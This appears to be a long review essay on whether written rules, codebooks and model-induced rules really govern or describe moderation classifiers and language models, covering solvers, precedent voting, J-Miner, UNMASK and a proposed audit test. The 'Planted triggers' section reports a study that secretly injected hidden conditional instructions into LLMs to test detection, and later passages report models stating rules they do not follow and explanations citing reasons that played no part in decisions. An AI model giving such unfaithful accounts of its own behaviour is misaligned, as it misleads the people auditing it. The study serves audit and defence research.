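When the researchers reworded each question in six ways, such as by adding distracting details or an annoyed tone, the solver method's accuracy fell by at most 7 percentage points. The comparison probably understates how well the prompts work. The direct answers to the tax questions averaged only 28 tokens, which leaves little room for calculation, while the completed forms averaged 606. The leading models of 2026, none of which were tested, might do much better without a solver.

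The tax results also show the method's main weakness, which is that the solver follows a logic program that may be an incomplete translation of the rules. With each of the four models, the method scored 58% on the easiest questions, 28% on harder ones and 7% on the hardest. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors, so the limit is probably in the logic program they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the programs have known gaps. An auditor who reads only the English tax rules could therefore approve a correct text while the system applies an incomplete translation to everyone.

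*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a similar system for reviewing documents and includes a check on the translation. For each rule, the researchers take a passage that complies and rewrite it to break the rule. If the system misses the violation, a language model judges whether the logic or the extraction is at fault and revises whichever is.

A formal translation can also expose gaps in the original policy. For 94 of the 300 airline questions, the solver found two or three permissible fees, because the policy did not specify which of several bags was free. A language model would have picked one fee without anyone noticing that the policy allowed others. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the lowest fee.

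On workplace conduct, the solver did not clearly help, because the rules are simple and the hard part is judging the message. Granite flagged a reminder that using vape pens before meetings violates company policy, although the sender was enforcing the rule. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake, treating a statement that a chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. If the form asks whether a post is hateful, the model's answer practically decides the case. The solver guarantees that the same facts lead to the same result, but the label prior can still determine the facts.

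### Votes by past cases

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the policy from the decision. They developed their system, CaseLaw, at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. A trained model called NoteCap summarises each post in a fixed format that includes its main claim, its topic and the riskiest phrases in their original wording. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 that moderators have labelled. Each of these precedents that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a human moderator.

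Suppose a post explains how to get a court order against a violent husband. Eleven precedents are similar enough to count, seven labelled "high risk" and four "safe", so the post is labelled high risk by majority vote. The platform then exempts posts that only give legal information. If moderators relabel two of the seven high-risk precedents as safe, the vote becomes six to five for safe and the post passes. If they find and relabel only one, the vote is six to five for high risk, and the post is still labelled as it was under the old policy.

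Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, each labeled with one of four risk levels. They then added four exemptions, including one for legal information, and these together changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four risk levels. Precision is the share of posts given a label that should have it, and recall is the share of posts that should have a label that were given it.

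| Method | Original policy (precision / recall) | Revised policy (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Similar examples with their original labels | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

CaseLaw barely declined, but it also received the most help. If the changed labels were spread evenly, moderators' new judgments replaced the labels of about 8,000 precedents in its library. The method that used similar examples kept the old labels by design, so it was almost certain to decline. Class-RAG, which combines a fine-tuned model with retrieved examples, lost about 13 points. If its examples also received the new labels, this loss suggests that the fine-tuned model still followed the old policy. A fairer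 test would give the same relabelled posts to every method, including the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with the policy in its prompt.

When Lu and colleagues used NoteCap to summarize each of 5,000 posts five times, the system retrieved the same five most similar precedents every time. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries instead, the precedents changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. Once the system has retrieved the precedents, the count follows a fixed rule that anyone can check.

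But editing the policy has no effect until people relabel cases. Each precedent also has a written rationale that moderators can read, but the rationale does not affect the vote, so correcting a faulty one without changing the label would not change the system's decisions.

The make-up of the library can also affect the votes. The average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many precedents as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three-quarters of the precedents had near-duplicates. With only 1,000 precedents it was 64.0%, so a small community would struggle to use the method.

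### Rules that a model induced

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on rules that a language model induced from labelled examples. People wrote CoPE's original policies, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with its own policies. Language models wrote the SafePyramid policies, but from conversations and instructions about what kinds of rule to include. Policy-as-logic translated existing rules, and CaseLaw makes decisions without written rules.

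Induced rules would probably be harder for CoPE than the policies in its tests. CoPE's makers rejected unclear policies, while the rules in Yang and colleagues' experiments included vague ones such as "prioritize clarity and immediate comprehension". Binocular labeling could at least detect some of this vagueness. A language model could reword an induced rule, and a large change in the labels would show that the rule needs revision.

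Translation into logic would also separate usable rules from vague ones. A translator could turn the list o1 wrote for the Titanic passengers into a program almost line by line, but would have to invent the formula for Claude 3.5 Haiku's "adaptive sigmoid function". A solver would still apply a spurious rule, such as one that flags every phone number, just as it would a sound one.

CaseLaw uses the labelled examples directly instead of writing rules from them, so no rule-writer can misdescribe them. But if most of the spam in the library contains a phone number, the system may retrieve mostly spam when it checks a dentist's reminder that includes one. It would then block the reminder, and a reader would have no written rule about phone numbers to delete.

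## Rules written to describe another classifier

Many classifiers contain no written rules, but rules can be written afterwards to describe how they classify, much as a journalist might infer a school's unpublished admissions policy from a list of who got in. Editing these rules does not change the classifier, so there is no adherence to measure, and the rules' value depends on their fidelity.

### Rules from typical examples

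In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (June 2026), Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues tried this with MiniRocket, which classifies time series. These are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as hourly counts of pedestrians or the electrical trace of a heartbeat. For each class, a program picked three typical curves from the training data that MiniRocket had assigned to that class. GPT-5.1 looked at line plots of these curves and wrote a few short rules for each class. For the pedestrian counts, it wrote that curves in one class start at about 0.1 or higher and that curves in the other stay below about 0.1 at first.

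A separate call to GPT-5.1 then applied the rules to new curves to predict MiniRocket's labels. For comparison, GPT-5.1 also made predictions from the typical curves without any rules. The table also includes the scores of people in an earlier study who saw only typical curves.

| Dataset | People, typical curves only | GPT-5.1, typical curves only | GPT-5.1, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts (Chinatown) | 66% | 70% | 97% |
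| UMD, three classes | 96% | 38% | 92% |
| Heartbeats (ECG200) | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| Robot movements (Sony AIBO) | 72% | 58% | 57% |

The rules helped a great deal on the first two datasets and not at all on the others. On UMD, people didn't need rules, but GPT-5.1 did little better than guessing when it had only the curves, even though it could write good rules from them. The heartbeat classes are unequal in size, and the paper doesn't report the score for always naming the larger class, so 67% may be no better than that score.

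A reader applies the successful pedestrian rules by checking one stretch of the curve against a rough number. The heartbeat rules refer to several stretches and use words such as "often", "sharp" and "tends to", which two readers could apply differently. They also changed more from one attempt to the next. When GPT-5.1 wrote rules for the same heartbeat class again, the new and old texts had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.82 for one of the UMD classes.

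Twenty technically trained people also took the test, with ten curves from each of two datasets. Adding rules to the typical curves raised their agreement with MiniRocket from 80% to 93% on the pedestrian counts. On the heartbeats, agreement rose only from 77% to 79%, but their average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5.

Even the 97% on pedestrian counts doesn't show whether the rules describe MiniRocket or just the two kinds of day. MiniRocket's labels there match the true ones in 98% of cases, so a perfect description of the two kinds of day would score 98%. A perfect description of MiniRocket would differ from it only on the curves that MiniRocket gets wrong, which are about two in a test of 100.

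### Explanations that score well without explaining

The pedestrian classes have numbers for names, so a reader can't guess the label from the name. Poché and colleagues show how much this matters when the names are visible. One of their classifiers sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another treated words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against a dentist. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters predicted the classifier's labels equally well with either explanation, at 71%.

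When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as Class_0, the best explanation only revealed the missing names, for instance that Class_0 means "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such an explanation in every test of this kind as a baseline that any serious method has to beat.

### Rules over a classifier's internal words

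Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, built rules from what happens inside a classifier rather than from typical examples of its behavior. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, for each of six yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting spam texts or toxic comments. They then used their tool, also called J-Miner, to describe each classifier with a small set of variables and one rule that applies to every text. No language model writes prose here, but the variables have ordinary English words as names.

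As a language model processes a text, it holds a list of numbers for each position and updates the list layer by layer. J-Miner converts these numbers into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary and keeps the three highest-scoring words at each position in the middle and later layers. It discards words that appear in the task's instructions, such as "spam" or "toxic". A variable called "cash" is on if "cash" is among the remaining words at any position in the message, and off otherwise.

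To choose among thousands of candidates, J-Miner compares how often each variable is on in texts from the classifier's two classes:

Δ(v) = | share of positive texts with v on − share of negative texts with v on |

If "cash" were on in 70% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and in 5% of the rest, Δ would be 0.65. With the two classes weighted equally, a rule using only that variable would match the classifier on (1 + 0.65) / 2 = 82.5% of cases. J-Miner keeps the 16 variables with the largest gaps and fits two kinds of rule to them. A Boolean rule joins up to five conditions with AND, OR and NOT. A scorecard is a weighted sum like the one in *RLIE*, except that each variable counts as 1 or 0. It returns "positive" if the total is above zero.

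For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing" were on. The word "soooo" turned on "amazing". The scorecard gave "amazing" a positive weight and the other two negative weights, and the total was −2.255, so it classified the tweet as negative. The Boolean rule also classified it as negative, because a positive classification required "bad" and "worse" to be off.

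The table shows how often each kind of rule matched the classifier on new texts. The third column uses the same scorecard method, but its variables record whether each of 16 chosen words appears in the text.

| Task | Same answer every time | 16 literal words | Boolean rule | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam texts | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
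| Formal writing | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

The scorecards averaged 88.8% agreement, and a single variable reached 76.7%. Because the classes are roughly equal in size, these figures are less inflated than those in the lopsided kappa example, though 75% on sarcasm is still only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. The average fell slightly with size, from 89.9% to 89.3% and 87.7%. Nobody seems to have tried to project this decline onto models hundreds of times larger, and three sizes are too few to do so.

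J-Miner's rules are harder to interpret than they look. When a variable was on, its printed word appeared in the text less than 10% of the time on average. In one toxic comment, "hate" was on because of the words "dark" and "shameless". Gao and colleagues warn that NOT "bad" in a rule means only that "bad" was missing from the internal readings. When they counted a variable as on only if its word also appeared in the text, and fitted the weights again, average fidelity dropped to 63.3%, below that of the literal-word rules. Someone who read the variable names literally would therefore predict this classifier poorly. The program that scored 88.8% had access to the classifier's internal numbers, which a moderator reading the printed rule doesn't have.

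Gao and colleagues tested the rules on 281 texts that the classifiers had labelled wrongly, the most useful cases for telling whether a rule describes the classifier or the task. The scorecards reproduced 66% of the wrong labels and the literal-word rules 51%. But scorecards that used the same variables with weights fitted to the correct labels still reproduced 64%. The scorecards' agreement with the classifiers' errors therefore comes mostly from the variables, which are readings of the classifier's own state, and hardly at all from their weights.

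They also tested whether the classifier depends on the words that a rule identifies. For each text, they took the active variable with the largest weight, deleted the words where it had appeared and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did so in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% after deleting the same number of random words. The rules do identify words that matter to the classifier, but in about four cases out of ten the score moved in the opposite direction or didn't change.

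### The same verdict for different reasons

J-Miner's rules normally need the classifier to supply the values of their variables. To remove that need, Gao and colleagues trained a small model with 33 million parameters, the text reader, to predict the 16 values from the text alone. The scorecard then used the predicted values. A second version of the text reader was also trained on the classifier's verdicts, but the scorecard still made every final decision.

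| | Values from the classifier | Text reader trained on values | Text reader trained on values and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 values correct | 100% | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| Average number of wrong values | 0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Same decision as the scorecard with correct values | 100% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Same decision as the classifier | 88.8% | 91.1% | 93.3% |

The text reader got all 16 values right in fewer than one case in five, yet 88% of the scorecard's decisions stayed the same. Getting all 16 right is a strict test, but the reader got nearly four values wrong on average, which is a large error.

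Wrong values often leave the decision alone because the scorecard only adds them up. If z is the original total, wⱼ the weight of variable j, cⱼ its correct value and c̃ⱼ the predicted one, the new total is

z̃ = z + Σ wⱼ(c̃ⱼ − cⱼ)

and the verdict changes only if the errors push the total across zero. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the text reader missed "amazing" and turned on seven more negative variables. The total went from −2.255 to −8.782. The verdict was still negative, but half of the 16 stated reasons were now wrong.

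The bottom row of the table is stranger, because the scorecard matched the classifier more often with wrong values than with correct ones. Errors that changed the total moved it towards the classifier's verdict 86% of the time, or 91% with the second text reader. On sarcastic headlines, where the predicted values were least accurate, agreement with the classifier rose from 75% to 85% and then to 89%. The text readers seem to have largely learned to predict the verdict and output values that fit it. Gao and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on the verdicts alone, with no variables or rule, and it matched the classifier 92.8% of the time, about as often as the better text reader.

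An auditor who measured only agreement on the final label would choose the second text reader, which is the worst at reporting the classifier's reasons. If a platform sent the reasons this reader reported to a user whose comment had been removed, the user could appeal by disputing a reason that played no part in the decision.

People can also predict a system's decisions without knowing what drives them. Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) saw explanations of an AI system's decisions that were correct to different degrees. Afterwards, 14 people in the group whose explanations were 100% correct could name the deciding feature, as could 17 in the 85% group, 4 in the 70% group and 2 in the 55% group. Even in the 100% and 85% groups, the people who predicted well were not always the ones who could name the feature.

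### Editing the case to test a reason

*UNMASK* tests for spurious cues by editing texts, much as Matton and colleagues edited their questions. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. A program runs the code on the labelled data and keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate samples. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

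The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, two old classifiers with roughly 110 and 125 million parameters, on judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Of 625 proposed patterns, ten passed the statistical checks. Rewriting confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. In one confirmed pattern, both classifiers were more likely to answer "follows" when the two sentences shared more than half the words of the shorter one. Removing this overlap lowered BERT's probability for that answer by about 13 percentage points.

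The pattern with the strongest link to a label failed the test on both classifiers. It requires a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second, and it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten. The researchers take this as evidence that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. They report an average drop of 7.4 points for the pattern, which is larger than the drops for two patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few cases to confirm an effect.

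On film reviews, the method found many words associated with a positive or negative label, such as "terrible", but confirmed none as a shortcut. Removing the words while keeping the meaning changed the average probability by less than one percentage point. The classifier evidently picked up the reviewer's opinion from the rest of the text.

All ten patterns passed the rewriting test on toxic comments, including mentions of race or religion and insults such as "idiot". The test shows that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether it should. Many people would want a toxicity filter to react to "idiot" and ignore the word "Muslim". The measured effects ranged from 24 to 67 points on BERT, but these are upper limits for the individual patterns, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment together. Part of the effect measured for a mention of religion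 could therefore have come from an insult in the same comment. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed on BERT.

The code defines each pattern precisely, but the English description beside it can mislead. One confirmed pattern is described as "contradictory absolutes" in both sentences, but its code returns true when exactly one of them contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". The pair "She arrived late" and "She never complained" fits the code, though the sentences don't contradict each other. A language model had checked the code against the description and passed it. An auditor who read only the English would misunderstand what the experiment had confirmed.

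### Planted triggers

Researchers can test a description more strictly if they planted the correct rule themselves. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, asked language models to explain thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. A program secretly added an instruction whenever a topic met a chosen condition. For example, it told the model to write several paragraphs if the topic was uncommon and usually discussed in positive terms. Sovrano then tested whether methods for extracting rules could recover the condition from the topics and answers.

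The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model first rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as how common or controversial it is. Programs measured properties of the model's answers, such as length and readability, and the model supplied some further ratings. A statistical method could then search these numbers for rules. Across the models, there were 14 pairs to find, each consisting of a planted condition and a property it affected.

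Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, extends the older RuleFit. Both grow many small decision trees, turn their branches into candidate rules and keep those that help predict the answers. RuleSHAP first estimates how much each quality contributes to the predictions overall, then favours rules that use the important qualities.

| Method | Top rule exactly matches the planted one | Top rule picks out the same topics (correlation) |
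|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0% | – |
| RuleFit | 31% | 0.75 |
| RuleSHAP | 57% | 0.76 |

RuleFit and RuleSHAP have practically equal Matthews correlation coefficients (last column), although RuleSHAP found the exact condition nearly twice as often. A test of fidelity alone would not have shown this difference, because a rule with an extra condition or a slightly wrong threshold can still pick out almost the same topics. Most of the failures were rules of this kind. Their errors would matter to someone making a prediction about an unusual topic that falls between the right threshold and the wrong one.

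How often RuleSHAP found the planted rule also depended on the rule's form. It ranked the exact rule first for 67% of conditions on one quality, 72% of those that combined two, and only 40% of those with gaps, such as a rating of 1, 3 or 5 but not 2 or 4. Real policies with exceptions often have such gaps.

An auditor would also need to know how many rules to read, since RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 for each model. In one example from GPT-4o, the planted condition for long answers was easy to pick out because it ranked first with an importance score of 2,006, while the next rule scored 111. When the scores are closer together, the auditor has to choose among plausible rules without knowing which is correct.

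Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with the leading models of 2026. Better models might follow the hidden instructions more consistently, which would make the conditions easier to recover. The design already made recovery easier in another way, because Sovrano defined every planted condition using the same 11 qualities that the extraction methods were given. If the program had lengthened its answers for topics whose names contain a digit, no rule on any of the lists could have included that condition.

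## What reviewers learn by reading the rules

Most reviews of a rulebook are less demanding than these experiments. A reviewer reads the rules and checks whether they make sense, whether any conflict and whether anything is missing. Such reviews find real faults, but it is harder to tell how many of a classifier's errors those faults explain.

### Why a label came out wrong

In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Tai and Li propose an audit of the cases where a model's label differs from the reference label. For each common type of disagreement, a reviewer reads five to ten documents beside the codebook and decides whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the codebook's wording is unclear or contradictory in a way that an editor can fix, the codebook lacks a criterion and an expert has to make a new decision, or the reference label itself is doubtful. The researchers reword the codebook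 only when its wording is at fault, since rewriting rules to match doubtful labels could raise the score without improving the rules.

One of their codebooks sorts statements that national leaders make about European Council summits. A leader can claim credit, share it with the EU or other countries, or shift blame. A statement that does none of these is "descriptive". Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, labelled 70 of 172 statements descriptive. According to the reference labels, 29 of those 70 (41%) assigned credit or blame, and the model correctly labelled 41 of the 50 descriptive statements.

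The reviewers traced the problem to a contradiction in the codebook. One clause classifies statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but another passage allows leaders to take credit for future actions. An invented statement such as "Europe should adopt the plan my government drew up" fits both. Tai and Li added two sentences explaining that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On 321 new statements, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653, and average F1 over the four categories rose from 0.651 to 0.679.

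The contradiction was real, but correcting it left most of the errors in place. The published scores imply that the number of statements wrongly called descriptive fell from 48 to 36 on the new data, and only from 29 to 27 on the statements that had exposed the contradiction. The model may have misapplied the corrected clause in some of the remaining cases, but the paper doesn't report how many errors had each cause.

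The same audit of the Pakistan codebook from the swap tests found faults in both the text and the reference labels. The entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. Of 50 reports that belonged under "Other", Llama put 15 under assassination. Rewriting the two entries raised F1 for "Other" on new reports from 0.429 to 0.535. But of six very similar reports of security forces attacking militants' hideouts or houses, three were labeled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants. Llama gave all six the same label, so three counted as errors.

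Even people may need more than the written text to apply a codebook consistently. After several rounds of training, coders using the credit codebook reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably developed shared habits that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who took part in that training could easily think the text is clearer than it is.

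A sensible clarification can also help one executor and harm another. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, tended to classify jointly claimed credit as a leader's own. A passage written to correct this raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 on new statements. The same passage lowered Llama's F1 for shared credit by 0.029 and its average F1 over all categories by 0.035.

### Rules that look right

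People wrote those codebooks, but in *From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) a model wrote its rules from labelled examples. Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, sorted products from the online shop Flipkart into 351 categories. The system found pairs of categories that the model often confused. For each misclassified example, the model explained what should have pointed to the correct category, and it then condensed the explanations for each pair into one rule.

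The three researchers drew 50 rules at random, and each reviewed all of them. They saw each rule beside example products from both categories, including some that the model had misclassified. They rejected any rule that was incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful. Of their 150 judgements, 131 (87.3%) were acceptances. They don't report how often they agreed with one another. The 19 rejections involve between 7 and 19 rules, so 14% to 38% of the rules were rejected by at least one reviewer.

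Most of the rules therefore look right to people who built the system and have examples in front of them. The review can't show that the rules caused any decisions. An average product's prompt contained 28 rules, and Gupta and colleagues never removed one to see what changed. The rules did help as a set. The share of products for which the model chose a wrong category when the correct one was among the options fell from 21.9% to 17.1%. A few of the 455 rules could account for most of that gain.

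A stricter review would include rules that deserve rejection. The researchers could easily have made some, because in another experiment they replaced half of the training labels at random before the model wrote its rules. If reviewers accepted nearly as many of those rules, a score of 87.3% would be weak evidence that the original rules are good.

Approval by one reviewer is even weaker evidence. In *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (2026), one person checked 436 model-written rules about physiological recordings against a fixed list of criteria. Faults observed in the project included invented citations and shifting numerical thresholds. An AI system then checked 50 of the approved rules and rated about half as needing further testing or clearer conditions.

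### Asking experts about disputed cases

A long codebook takes time to review, so it helps to know where to look. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between models as a guide. Their codebook describes 29 things that a mathematics tutor might do, such as asking a student to explain an answer. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks by tutors. If p_c is the share of the n models that chose category c, the disagreement over a remark is

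D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

D is 0 when all six models agree and 1 when all six differ. A three-to-three split gives 1 / 2.585, or about 0.39. Averaging D over the remarks that models placed in each category shows which codebook entries cause the most disagreement.

The researchers tried three ways of consulting experts and chose 12 categories for each: four with high disagreement, four with medium and four with low. Two experts edited revisions proposed by GPT-5.6-sol, answered its questions about the disputes, or labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons. GPT-5.6-sol turned the answers and labels into new codebook text. The same six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, then applied each codebook to 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labelled.

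| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' first version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

Reading and editing proposed rules hardly changed accuracy, while deciding particular cases raised it by more than 11 points. The experts presumably knew how to classify a remark but couldn't tell how the models would apply a plausible definition. Editing also took less time and covered fewer entries, which may explain part of the difference.

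The comparison with six months of work is less impressive than it looks, because the same two experts had already spent those months on the project and the 300 hours include all their labelling. Because He and colleagues did not try the method on randomly chosen remarks, the experts' reasons may have mattered more than the selection of cases. Labelling did help most where the models had disagreed most. The weighted F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568 on the ten most disputed categories and from 0.660 to 0.727 on the ten least disputed.

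Disagreement can also expose conflicts between rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for their behaviour. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios that produced strong disagreement, and some of these scenarios exposed direct conflicts between principles. Like binocular labeling, though, this approach misses any misreading that the models share.

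### Faults on the page and faults in the executor

Reading a rule works best for finding faults visible in its text. A reviewer can strike out a criterion that the law forbids, such as a loan applicant's religion, or question one that seems irrelevant. One of the Flipkart rules assigns a listing to gardening tools rather than plants partly because it mentions price and shipping. A seller of tomato seedlings may also mention shipping, so this cue looks spurious.

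Contradictions and gaps are harder to see, because a reviewer has to compare passages or think of a case that no rule covers. Flipkart's list of categories has "Car Interior & Exterior" and "Car Interior" in different branches. Confusing the two caused 114 of the system's 737 remaining errors, and no rule about the products could have reliably separated these categories. Only someone who knows the task can spot a false statement about it, such as the claim that the logic puzzles always have definitive answers.

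Reviewers can't tell from reading a rule whether the executor ignores it or reacts to a cue it doesn't mention. Asking the executor which rules it used doesn't settle this, because it can cite a suitable passage after deciding on other grounds. A rule may also be unnecessary even when every decision agrees with it. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models made decisions under rules that excluded personal stories as evidence. Deleting those rules had an average effect of only 0.9%, so the models mostly disregarded the stories even without being told to.

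### A practical test

An organisation can check these things on its own classifier by having people predict decisions from the rules, changing the rules one at a time, and repeating both exercises on different data. Researchers have used each part separately, but nobody seems to have published the full test for rules that a language model wrote from examples.

In the first step, a reader who hasn't seen the classifier's decisions predicts them from the rules alone, on cases that weren't used to write the rules. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) calls such prediction tasks forward simulation. A second reader, who sees only the category names, provides the baseline. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the classifier gets wrong. The tester should report these separately because they would otherwise distort the overall fidelity.

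If the reader agrees with the classifier on 90% of 200 randomly chosen cases, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The figure is much less certain for rare decisions. If the classifier flagged only 20 of the 200 cases and the reader predicted 18 of those flags, the 95% interval for fidelity on flagged cases runs from about 70 to 97%.

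The gain over the second reader has its own margin. Suppose that the second reader agrees with the classifier on 80% of the same cases. If only the first reader was right on 30 cases and only the second on 10, the gain is 20 / 200, or 10 points. Its margin is

1.96 × √(30 + 10 − 20² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.060

so the rules improved prediction by somewhere between 4 and 16 points. A larger panel of readers would show whether the result depends on these two people. It also helps to ask which clause decided each prediction, because only about half of the accurate predictors in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* could name the rule.

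In the second step, the tester deletes one rule, runs the same cases again and counts the changed decisions. The tester then reverses the rule, for instance by permitting what it prohibited, and checks whether decisions change as the reversed rule requires. Running the original prompt twice shows how many decisions change by chance, and replacing the rule with irrelevant text of the same length controls for prompt length. If two rules cover the same cases, deleting only one may change nothing, so the tester should also delete them together.

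Tai and Li give a rough calculation for planning the size of a codebook test, which also works here. If d of n decisions change, all in the same direction, the measured effect is d/n and its standard error is about √d / n. The effect divided by its error is therefore √d. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, this ratio should be about 2.8, which requires

d ≈ 2.8² ≈ 8

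Testing a rule that decides a share p of cases takes a sample of about 8/p cases, or 400 for a rule that decides 2% of them. If deleting a rule changes none of 200 decisions, the rule could still decide up to about 1.5% of cases. Testing a rare rule takes fewer cases if they are chosen because the rule applies to them.

The two steps can give different answers. A reader may predict decisions well even though deleting rules doesn't change them, as with the spam filter that checks for deception regardless of its rule. If deleting rules changes many decisions but the reader predicts badly, the rules have an effect that the reader can't work out from their wording.

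The third step is to repeat both exercises on data from another source or period, and on cases where a likely cue and the intended concept lead to different labels, like the 30 awkward messages in the spam example.

Changing only the wording of the cases can make a large difference. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their rules for 45 kinds of harmful request, then used the rules to predict whether each model would refuse. The models were describing themselves, so the test measures fidelity, not adherence. Average agreement between the predictions and the models' behavior ranged from 25% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) to 80% for OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is undisclosed. But for 13 of the 45 kinds of request, o4-mini gave no rule clear enough to test.

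DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) stated rules under which it would refuse every harmful request in the main set, but it refused only 66% of the requests in their original wording and 14% of the reworded versions. All four models in the audit are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the leading models of 2026.
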